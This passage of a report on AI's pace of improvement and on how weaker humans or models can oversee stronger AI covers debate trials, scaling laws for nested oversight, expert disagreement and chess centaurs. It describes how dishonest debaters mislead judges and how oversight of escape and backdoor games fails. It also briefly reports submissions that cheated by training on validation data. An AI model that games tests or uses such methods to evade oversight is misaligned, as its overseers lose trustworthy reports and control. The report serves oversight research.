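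### Whether AI's pace is steady

Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has not followed a straight line, which is the simplest projection. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

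If the same change of pace applied on the study's scale, a straight line through all the years would understate the recent pace. If the pace rose by 90% in April 2024 and the crossings of December 2022 and May 2025 stayed fixed, the model frontier would have been gaining about 1.1 points a year by May 2025 and would reach the top performer in about February 2027.

A further acceleration may have begun in October 2025. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its Claude models. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain, and would not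 have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that progress on AECI had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this may be because the scale understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

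Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the change because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to take part of METR's case on trust.

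METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works out what that would require. Capability depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so to double overall progress, researchers would have to improve methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Testing ideas also takes computing power. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much effective labour.

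Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so AI's contribution would have to keep growing to hold the faster pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the necessary boost to labour is perhaps tenfold by now. The doubled pace could therefore fall back if AI's help stops growing, or rise further if better AI speeds up the research that produces the next model. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

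### Moving the October 2027 date

At the study's original pace, AI in October 2025 was 24 months from reaching the top performer's level. If the pace became *k* times as fast that month, the remaining time would be 24 / *k* months. Doubling the pace would leave 12 months, so AI would reach that level in about October 2026 instead of October 2027. Going from domain expert to top performer would then take about 17 months instead of 29.

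| Pace after October 2025 | Where the figure comes from | Top-performer date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | The study's straight line | October 2027 |
| 1.1 times | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | August 2027 |
| 1.4 times | All developers included | March 2027 |
| 2 times | METR's overall conclusion | October 2026 |
| 3 times | A rate that would not have surprised METR | June 2026 |

The October 2026 date illustrates how much the pace matters and is not a finding. METR measured one developer's models, while the study's line follows the three best models from any developer, so 1.4 may be the better multiplier for that line. METR's figure also includes models that Anthropic had not released, and most institutions will only ever oversee released ones.

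AECI and the study's 30-benchmark version of the Rosetta scale are also different measures, so doubling the pace on one need not double it on the other. The baselines differ too. METR compared recent progress with the period after March 2024, when Epoch AI's index was already rising at nearly double its earlier rate, while the study's line also averages in the slower years. With both accelerations applied, the date would be about June 2026.

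October 2026 has passed, so in principle someone could check whether AI had reached the top-performer level by then. They would need top performers' scores on the hardest benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, and the study had no such scores.

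## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger performers

Once an AI system works as well as the best people in a field, every human judge of its work is weaker than the system. Researchers can study this situation in advance by giving a judge less knowledge than the performer, or by having a weak AI model judge a strong one.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

In one puzzle, the solver must find which of the numbers 13, 29, 37, 44, 58, 61, 76, 83, 95 and 102 add up to exactly 229. There are 1,023 possible selections, and someone without a good method may try many of them. But anyone given the answer 29, 44, 61 and 95 can confirm it with three additions. With 40 numbers there are more than a trillion selections, but checking a proposed answer still takes at most 39 additions, so a person could oversee a far stronger solver of this puzzle indefinitely.

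Now suppose the solver reports that no selection adds up to 230. No short sum confirms this, so the checker has to trust the solver or work through the selections. Many claims that overseers have to judge have the same form. To report that a scan shows no bleeding, or that a program has no security flaws, is to say that a search found nothing, and a checker who wants to be sure has to repeat it.

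Other faults don't show when the work is checked. Suppose an AI system designs a database that passes every test but becomes unusably slow once it holds three years of orders. By then, the person who approved it may have approved dozens of designs with the same fault.

Long pieces of work cause a different problem. If an argument has 400 steps and one is wrong, a reviewer with time for 40 randomly chosen steps has a 10% chance of looking at the flawed one. A reviewer who reads all 400 may still miss the flaw, and if they wrongly doubt 1% of sound steps, they will also raise about four false alarms. Formal proof checking, in which a computer program verifies every step, avoids this, but most work is not written in a form that a program can verify.

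### Debate between two AI systems

A second AI system can make some of these claims checkable. If the solver says that no selection adds up to 230, a rival with an incentive to find a counterexample can search for one and reply "13, 58, 76 and 83". The judge then needs only three additions, rather than a search of its own, to see that the solver is wrong.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides which is right. Debate is one of several methods of scalable oversight, which are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided.

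The theory relies on the opponent to choose what the judge examines. Suppose a report rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for four levels, so that it depends on 10,000 simple facts, more than any judge could check. In a debate, the opponent picks the claim it thinks is false from the first ten, then does the same with the ten beneath that claim, and after four choices the judge has one simple fact to check. A capable opponent can lead the judge to an error if the report is wrong, but every fact in a sound report will hold up, so a debater who expects a good opponent does better by telling the truth.

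This fails if the opponent can't find the error. An opponent may be able to tell that a conclusion is false, perhaps because it contradicts something well established, without knowing which of the 10,000 facts is wrong. If only one is false, an opponent choosing at random would pick it once in 10,000 debates. The debater defending the report may not know where the flaw is either. The judge usually sees the opponent challenge a fact that holds up, just as in a debate about a sound report. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

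When OpenAI ran debates between people, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find, according to AISI. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano suggested cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity. The opponent questions a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which can't adjust its meaning to suit what came later.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two theoretical results on debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In their 2023 design, the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation even if the dishonest side has vastly more. Their 2025 design, prover–estimator debate, aims to reduce the risk from persuasive arguments that are difficult for the judge to evaluate.

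### Human trials of debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. The first, in 2022, found that short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on questions about long texts. In 2023 Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges were then more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges in the same kind of test, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

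Hiding the text probably accounts for part of this success. A debater who quotes the relevant passage gives the judge evidence they lacked, which is easier than helping someone evaluate evidence they already have. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when judges could see all the information. Someone checking a proof or a program can usually see all of it and still not know whether it is right.

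Carro and colleagues withheld no information from the 507 people in their own trial. Participants judged claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Each chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns a side and at most 100 words a turn, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser.

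| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, with answers pooled by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected mistakes that the single adviser did not. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 right answers among 92 people). This improvement was statistically significant, as were both voting results. But participants started low because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. With so few people, the true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, so it may be no better than chance.

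Someone who is right 58% of the time should not overrule a system that is right 90% of the time every time they disagree. The result is more encouraging for training, where developers can combine many weak judgments, as long as the judges don't all make the same mistakes.

Confident answers were more likely to be right. Among participants pooled from two of the experiments, 61.3% of all answers after a debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of answers were that confident. An institution could get better judgments by accepting only confident ones, but it would lose nearly three-quarters of its oversight capacity.

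Discussing a debate in small groups did not improve participants' accuracy. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

Debate worked less reliably when Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. When several copies of the same model discussed a debate, outnumbered copies gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of different models, outnumbered models gave up wrong answers more often.

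Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. In their version, a strong model solves a problem and argues for its solution, a second copy of that model says whether it agrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. They compared this with a setup without the second copy, which acts as a critic, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no measurable difference in the other two. In one of the three, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles unaided, while the stronger model solved 62.5%. The critic raised this judge's score by 14 percentage points. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

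In the successful pairings, but not in the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less after receiving a critique and merely summarised it. With only five pairings, this pattern is tentative.

Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the formula for a competent overseer, *c* went up and *f* stayed about the same. An overseer needs this improvement most when the system is rarely wrong. Further rounds of argument did not improve on a single critique, so this kind of help can require few resources.

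People can benefit from critics too. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so whether the critic keeps up with the performer matters more than how good either is alone.

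### The size of the gap

None of these experiments shows how fast oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025) tried to measure this with games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. All the players and judges were AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

Engels and colleagues first needed to know how general ability translates into skill at a particular task. They measured general ability, *g*, with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then gave each model separate Elo ratings for playing the overseer and the opponent in each game. Their proposed curve has two plateaus joined by a slope:

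- If *g* is below a lower threshold *g₁*, task rating = E₁
- If *g* is between *g₁* and an upper threshold *g₂*, task rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁)
- If *g* is above *g₂*, task rating = E₂

On the lower plateau, a player has too little general ability to play at all, like a toddler at chess. On the slope, each extra point of general ability adds *α* points of skill at the task. On the upper plateau, more general ability adds no skill, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

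They tested the curve on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds next, the player can add enough to make the two moves sum to five. The models played by writing programs. Weak models' programs played badly and stronger models' programs played better, but once models had found the winning strategy, greater general ability made no difference.

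The upper plateau limits how far a performer's skill can exceed that of its human overseer. Suppose a judge has a general rating of 1,000 and the system it oversees has 1,400. In some task, skill rises by half a point for each point of general rating between 900 and 1,300, and is flat outside that range. If the same curve applies to both, the judge is 50 points above the lower plateau and the system is 200 points above it. The gap between them is 150 points instead of 400, and the judge's chance of winning is about 30% instead of 9%. That chance stays the same if the system's general rating rises to 1,800.

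Engels and colleagues applied the method to four oversight games.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Nested success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters' ratings stayed level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden opponent | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improved, opponents faster | 10.0% |
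| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | Overseers improved, opponents stayed roughly level | 9.4% |

The success rates are for nested oversight, not for a single judge facing an opponent 400 points stronger. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

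The number of steps affects the chance of success, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the overseer's role in a game is easier by the equivalent of 400 Elo points. A single step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Each smaller step is more likely to succeed, but adding steps creates more chances to fail. If the overseer had no advantage, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

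Even in Debate, the most favourable of these games, nested oversight across a 400-point gap failed nearly half the time. Engels and colleagues found even lower success rates with stronger systems. For comparison, they note that the United States requires aircraft to have fewer than one fatal failure in 100,000 hours of flight.

The results depend heavily on the tasks. The debates in the main results used questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On another set of questions, greater ability did little to improve either judges or debaters. In Wargames, another AI model decided who had won. People have no rating on the scale, so nobody can say when a system will be 400 points above a radiologist. Still, the Debate results suggest that choosing a task where a stronger performer gains little advantage could keep a human judge useful for longer than improving the judge would.

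### Experts outside their exact specialty

Judges in oversight experiments are often laypeople or weak models. Institutions will usually employ experts, but an expert in the right field may still not know the exact subject of the work.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked five experts, four with PhDs, to assess research reports that AI systems had written. In one part of the study, the experts chose existing computer science questions within or near their own field. In another, they wrote their own questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research.

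The experts marked passages that they thought were irrelevant to the question, and an AI judge did the same. Hwang and colleagues then showed them cases where the AI judge disagreed, along with its reasons. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the AI's, or accept the AI's answer as a reasonable difference of opinion. They kept their own answer in 15 to 17% of cases, both on existing questions and on questions they had written. But they switched to the AI's answer significantly more often on the existing questions. On the questions they had written, they tended to call the disagreement subjective instead.

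Deferring may be right, since the AI judge may have noticed something the expert missed. Nobody had an independent answer to show who was right, as patients' later diagnoses sometimes can when doctors get AI advice. The sample was also tiny, and people may defend an answer to their own question for reasons other than knowledge. But if the pattern holds more widely, fewer people will resist a plausible but wrong AI judgment than have the right qualifications. For example, a hospital's forty radiologists might include only two or three who specialise in a particular rare condition.

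### How little experts agree

In many fields, experts don't agree much with each other, which is a problem for an institution that can't score them against known answers and checks their agreement instead. When two of Hwang and colleagues' experts independently compared the same pair of reports, they gave the same verdict (one report better, the other better, or a tie) 55.0% of the time. Agreement rose to 82.9% on a count that was more lenient about ties, so many of the disagreements were between a tie and a preference. The experts also valued different things in a report, with one caring most about whether it was relevant and complete and another giving much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

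Committees also disagree. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. If committees had accepted a quarter of papers at random, that figure would have been three-quarters, so the reviewers were not just guessing, but the outcome for a borderline paper depended heavily on who read it.

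Kim and colleagues' study suggests that disagreement can be useful. They asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of the criticisms from an AI reviewer using GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's highest-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated human reviewers, but the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often significant.

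The human reviewers still found things the AI missed. A typical AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised. This figure exaggerates the human contribution, because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made about nine on average. Still, one would expect a result like this during a checking lag.

Pairs of human reviewers made similar points only 3% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs of AI reviewers. A second human reviewer therefore adds more new criticisms than a second AI reviewer does, but the low overlap also suggests that each person finds only a small part of what is wrong.

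Written standards can make experts agree more. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists about how they assess AI answers on the news and turned their reasoning into detailed rules. Two experts who applied the rules to new examples had agreement scores between 0.69 and 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The work comes from Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations. Agreement of this kind shows that two people read the rules the same way, but their judgments could still be wrong. Dooskin's website testers mostly agreed with each other and were mostly no better than chance.

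### Judging research plans

Research plans are among the hardest things to check, because a bad plan can waste months before anyone can tell, and even good plans may fail through bad luck. Research plans also matter for oversight because AI companies hope to use AI systems for safety research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

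Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on those pairs at 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Most models, including some that led other benchmarks, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how well each one answered it. Baig and colleagues think future models could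 close the gap with researchers.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, because nobody knows which of the proposals would have worked. Its results therefore don't show that people remain competent overseers of research plans. If the researchers' preferences were right 70% of the time, a judge who was always right would score only 70%. The 77% also comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because researchers had strong and clearly different opinions about them, so it overstates how well people agree on ordinary proposals.

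*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI with whole research communities. AI agents read the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then compared these with the papers published in those areas in 2026. The agents fell well short of matching the communities' choices. They were better at identifying the directions people pursued than the specific approaches. Here too, a proposal better than anything the community thought of would have counted against the AI.

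Results look very different when experiments have measurable outcomes. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model had to improve an AI system, for example by choosing better training data. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI system wrote all the code, so programming skill did not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same eight problems to 24 human experts, many from leading AI laboratories and universities, with at least two on each problem. The experts had the same coding system and computing budget, and could not use AI to design experiments.

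The main measure compares how much computing time the best expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3 against the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' ratios had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results, regardless of computing time, had improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

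TasteVal suggests that AI has passed good specialists at designing experiments where feedback is quick. It doesn't show that AI has crossed the whole human range, because the best of two or three experts on a problem is not a top performer in this report's sense. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems whose solutions are easy to score, and human oversight should last longest on such problems, because someone who could not have designed the experiments can still see whether the resulting system performs better on a held-out test.

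The score alone was not quite enough, because a model could cheat. An AI auditor read the records of every run and flagged suspicious submissions, and people confirmed each one before discarding it. About a third of the invalid submissions had used validation data for training, which the rules prohibited. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the current leading models. This arrangement saves a lot of human time, but people checked only the submissions the auditor flagged, so the study can't show how much cheating the auditor missed.

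### Human experiments still missing

AISI's research agenda calls for more experiments with people, and its questions include whether it helps to weight judgments by confidence, pool them, or let judges talk before deciding. The trial by Carro and colleagues begins to answer these. Weighting and pooling seemed to help and discussion didn't, but the trial used only one set of questions and one pair of debaters.

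Other experiments have not been run, or have not been run well enough. AISI points out that Michael and colleagues' debates did not use cross-examination, so no newer human trials have confirmed that cross-examination prevents debaters from winning through ambiguity. The experiment is hard to design because people can't return to an earlier state of mind to answer questions from it. When the agenda was written, prover–estimator debate had not been tested with humans either, although it is meant to deal with the arguments that defeated earlier debates.

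The agenda also covers how stable these methods are. If a small change in a question or argument can reverse the judge's decision, a capable system might be able to exploit the method even if its average results are good. AISI knew of no earlier work that had tested this with people.

Giving each judge longer to think may improve individual judgments but leaves fewer of them for training, and AISI wants to know whether people can tell which cases deserve the extra time. It also asks whether people make good use of the chance to question the stronger system, and which questions best reveal whether an answer is right.

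People who audit AI agents also have to stay alert when nearly everything they review is fine. An auditor who has read 500 harmless actions may not look closely at the next one, even if they did well in a short experiment where half the answers were wrong. AISI proposes testing how to keep auditors' attention on rare failures and which AI tools help them find flaws in unfamiliar code.

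## What people added to chess engines that were already stronger

Chess programs, or engines, have been stronger than human players for about twenty years, so chess has the longest record of a checking lag. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in 2006 an engine's rating passed the highest any human had reached. Yet for years afterwards, people working with engines could still do better than engines playing alone.

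An amateur who copies every move from an engine plays far better than before but adds nothing to the engine. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) makes this distinction in a review of 84 recent chess studies. Few of those studies looked at collaboration between people and AI, so most of the evidence on the lag comes from tournaments.

### Freestyle tournaments

In freestyle chess, entrants can use any help they like. A centaur is a human player who works with an engine but makes the final decisions. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight major freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008.

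When four entrants remained in the first event, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398, had won using three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters. Without computers, the higher-rated amateur would expect to score less than one point in 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

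Engines sometimes did well alone. In 2007 the engine Rybka, running on 32 processors, came first in the qualifier for the sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament but only sixth in the final, which a husband-and-wife team won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

The most direct comparison comes from a 2014 tournament in which 30 entrants could choose before each round whether to play as centaurs, with an engine's help, or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), written by the tournament's director, gives the results after 18 of 29 rounds. Centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against engines. They played White, which moves first, in 54 of those games, and scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. With equal numbers of each, they would have scored about 54%, a lead of roughly 30 Elo points. If the two sides were equally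 strong, chance would still split 37 decisive games at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

The centaurs' lead came entirely from games against ordinary engines. They scored evenly against the two entrants that used a private engine on powerful computers, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

By 2017, any advantage centaurs had over engines had become hard to see. Ozymandias posted an interim table from another freestyle event in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. Among entrants who had played 20 games, the top two had 11.5 points each and were not marked as centaurs, while the best centaurs had 11. Most entrants had drawn at least 80% of their games. Some labels were wrong and one of the leaders had faced unusually weak opponents, so the table doesn't show that engines had become better than centaurs.

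### How people directed the engines

According to Nickel, centaurs gave critical positions more time, compared engines that disagreed, chose between moves the engines rated equally, and steered toward positions that suited them. They also lost time operating the software and made mistakes that an engine playing alone would not have made.

One centaur, Erdogan Günes, missed a win in 2014 because several engines rated the winning move, a queen check, as no better than a draw. In later tests on one computer, the engine Stockfish took three minutes to find the check. When someone entered the check and the next few moves by hand, it found the winning continuation in half a minute. Günes could have found the win by making the engine look further along that line, but he trusted its first evaluation too much, according to Nickel.

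Correspondence players have days to do this kind of work on each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) describes how the winner of the 32nd world title used two powerful computers but made the final decision on every move.

In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards made a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight. Engines had rated the move badly even after days of analysis, perhaps because they stop examining lines that look lost early on. But four moves later, White could sacrifice the bishop next to Black's king and win by force. When Edwards had the engines start from the sacrifice, they rated the position as winning. He had written a book about that sacrifice, so he had a reason to look for it. Viswanathan Anand, a former world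 champion, soon reached the same position and played a different move.

An engine can look only a limited number of moves ahead, and players say anything further away is beyond its horizon. Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) gives an example in which engines of the time favored a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards passed up the pawn and reached a different endgame, which was winning but lay beyond the engines' horizon.

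Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, described a similar routine in an interview with Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*. He plays out the engine's suggestions, judges the resulting positions, then goes back and makes the engine examine moves that neither of them had considered. He was ninth in the US rankings with a computer from 2008, so the newest hardware wasn't essential. Powerful computers did help, though, and Edwards attributes the Russian team's poor result in a correspondence Olympiad mainly to sanctions that cut its players off from them.

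In these examples the person often proposed a move and the engine checked it, which is the reverse of how people usually imagine oversight. People may therefore be able to improve a system's results by suggesting what to examine, even when they can't judge its answers unaided.

### World championship games that end in draws

*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* says that neural network engines, which learn how to evaluate positions, changed everything. When Edwards ran cherished old games through them, almost all turned out to contain serious errors. Edwards won the world title on a tie-break over three others, with only two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In 2018, Morrow doubted that self-taught engines such as Leela would catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases, which suggests that even an expert who works with engines every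 day can misjudge how soon they will improve.

Draws had become common well before this. The figures up to the 32nd final come from CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America.

| World final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 36% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 69% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |
| 34th | Since December 2024 | 100% of games finished by August 2026 |

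The 32nd final had a lower share of draws than the 30th only because one player lost 13 of 16 games. Among the other 16 players, 116 of 120 games were drawn. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), every game in the 33rd final was drawn except for ten wins that followed the sudden death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, and ten players shared the title. According to Tani's next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them drawn.

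That makes about 183 games in a row without a win on the board. If wins had remained as common as they were among those 16 players in the 32nd final, the chance of such a run would have been about 1 in 500. The unfinished games may be more likely to produce a winner, since players tend to agree to draws quickly when neither sees a chance to win, but wins have clearly become rarer.

### How long the lag lasted

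The lag could be dated from Deep Blue's win in 1997 or, more safely, from the rating record in 2006. Its end depends on what counts as the last sign that people were helping.

| Last sign that people were helping | Date | Years after 1997 | Years after 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs outscore engines in a freestyle event | 2014 | 17 | 8 |
| Edwards beats Lobanov with a move engines had rejected | 2017 | 20 | 11 |
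| Last world final with wins on the board | 2022 | 25 | 16 |

The checking lag in chess was therefore about 8 to 16 years, counted from 2006. The evidence for the lower end is better, though the centaurs' lead in 2014 was small. The 2017 game, which the winner chose to write about, shows that a person could still find something engines missed, but it doesn't show that people improved engines' results on average. Wins in the 32nd final could have come from better computers or from errors such as the clerical one.

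The lag may not have ended yet. Everyone in a correspondence final can use an engine and their own judgment, so the results don't compare centaurs with engines playing alone. If both sides defend well enough to draw, a person who prevents a rare mistake gets the same result as one who contributes nothing.

Suppose an engine playing alone would lose one game in 200 and a person could prevent every such loss. The engine would have to play about 600 games alone to have a 95% chance of losing at least once. An entrant in a 17-player final plays 16 games, so the engine would need to enter about 37 finals, each lasting two years or more. The human contribution may have ended years ago or become too small for tournaments to detect.

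### Choosing between two players' moves

The tournament results combine the effects of human judgment, hardware and preparation. Shoresh and Loewenstein isolated one part of a centaur's job, deciding whose move to play. Their simulated team paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play as people do, at about 1900 Elo, with a version of Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two programs proposed different moves, a manager chose between them.

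In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Each manager's team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, playing each of 500 opening positions once as White and once as Black. The table gives the average score per game, which the Elo formula converts into a gain over Maia alone.

| Who chose the move | Average score | Elo gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 | – |
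| Leela alone | 0.35 | −35 |
| Chess expert, shallowest search | 0.48 | 55 |
| Chess expert, best result with deeper search | 0.50 | 70 |
| Manager trained on the team's results | 0.54 | 100 |
| Oracle | 0.80 | 310 |

The "expert" was a stronger version of Stockfish, not a person. With its deepest search, it would have scored 0.94 playing alone, about 550 Elo points above Maia. But when it chose between the other programs' moves, it raised the team's rating by at most about 70 points, and deeper search added little.

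Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect a form of the curse of knowledge. The expert rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it could choose the first move of a plan that Maia and Leela were too weak to carry out.

The trained manager was given no chess knowledge at the start. It received only the position, not the two proposed moves, and had to predict which member would do better there. When the members disagreed during training, Shoresh and Loewenstein played the game out from each member's move and used the results to train the manager. The manager beat the expert by a statistically significant margin.

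The oracle could simulate both team members and the opponent, which no real manager could do during a game. It played out the game from each proposed move and chose the move with the better outcome. It scored 0.80, so better choices between the same two players could have improved the team far more than either practical manager did.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and paired it with three increasingly strong versions of Leela, strengthening the opponents to match. In the team with the smallest gap in strength, both practical managers improved on Leela alone, and the expert did better than the trained manager. In the other two teams, neither practical manager helped, though the oracle still improved the results considerably.

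The oracle rarely chose the weaker player's move, so a few decisions apparently accounted for most of the gain. Suppose the weaker player is right in 3 of every 100 disagreements and all mistakes are equally bad. A manager that finds two of those three cases helps only if it wrongly overrules the stronger player in fewer than two of the other 97. A person overseeing a much stronger AI system faces the same problem, because they may have something valuable to contribute without being able to tell when.

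### Knowing the system and knowing the subject

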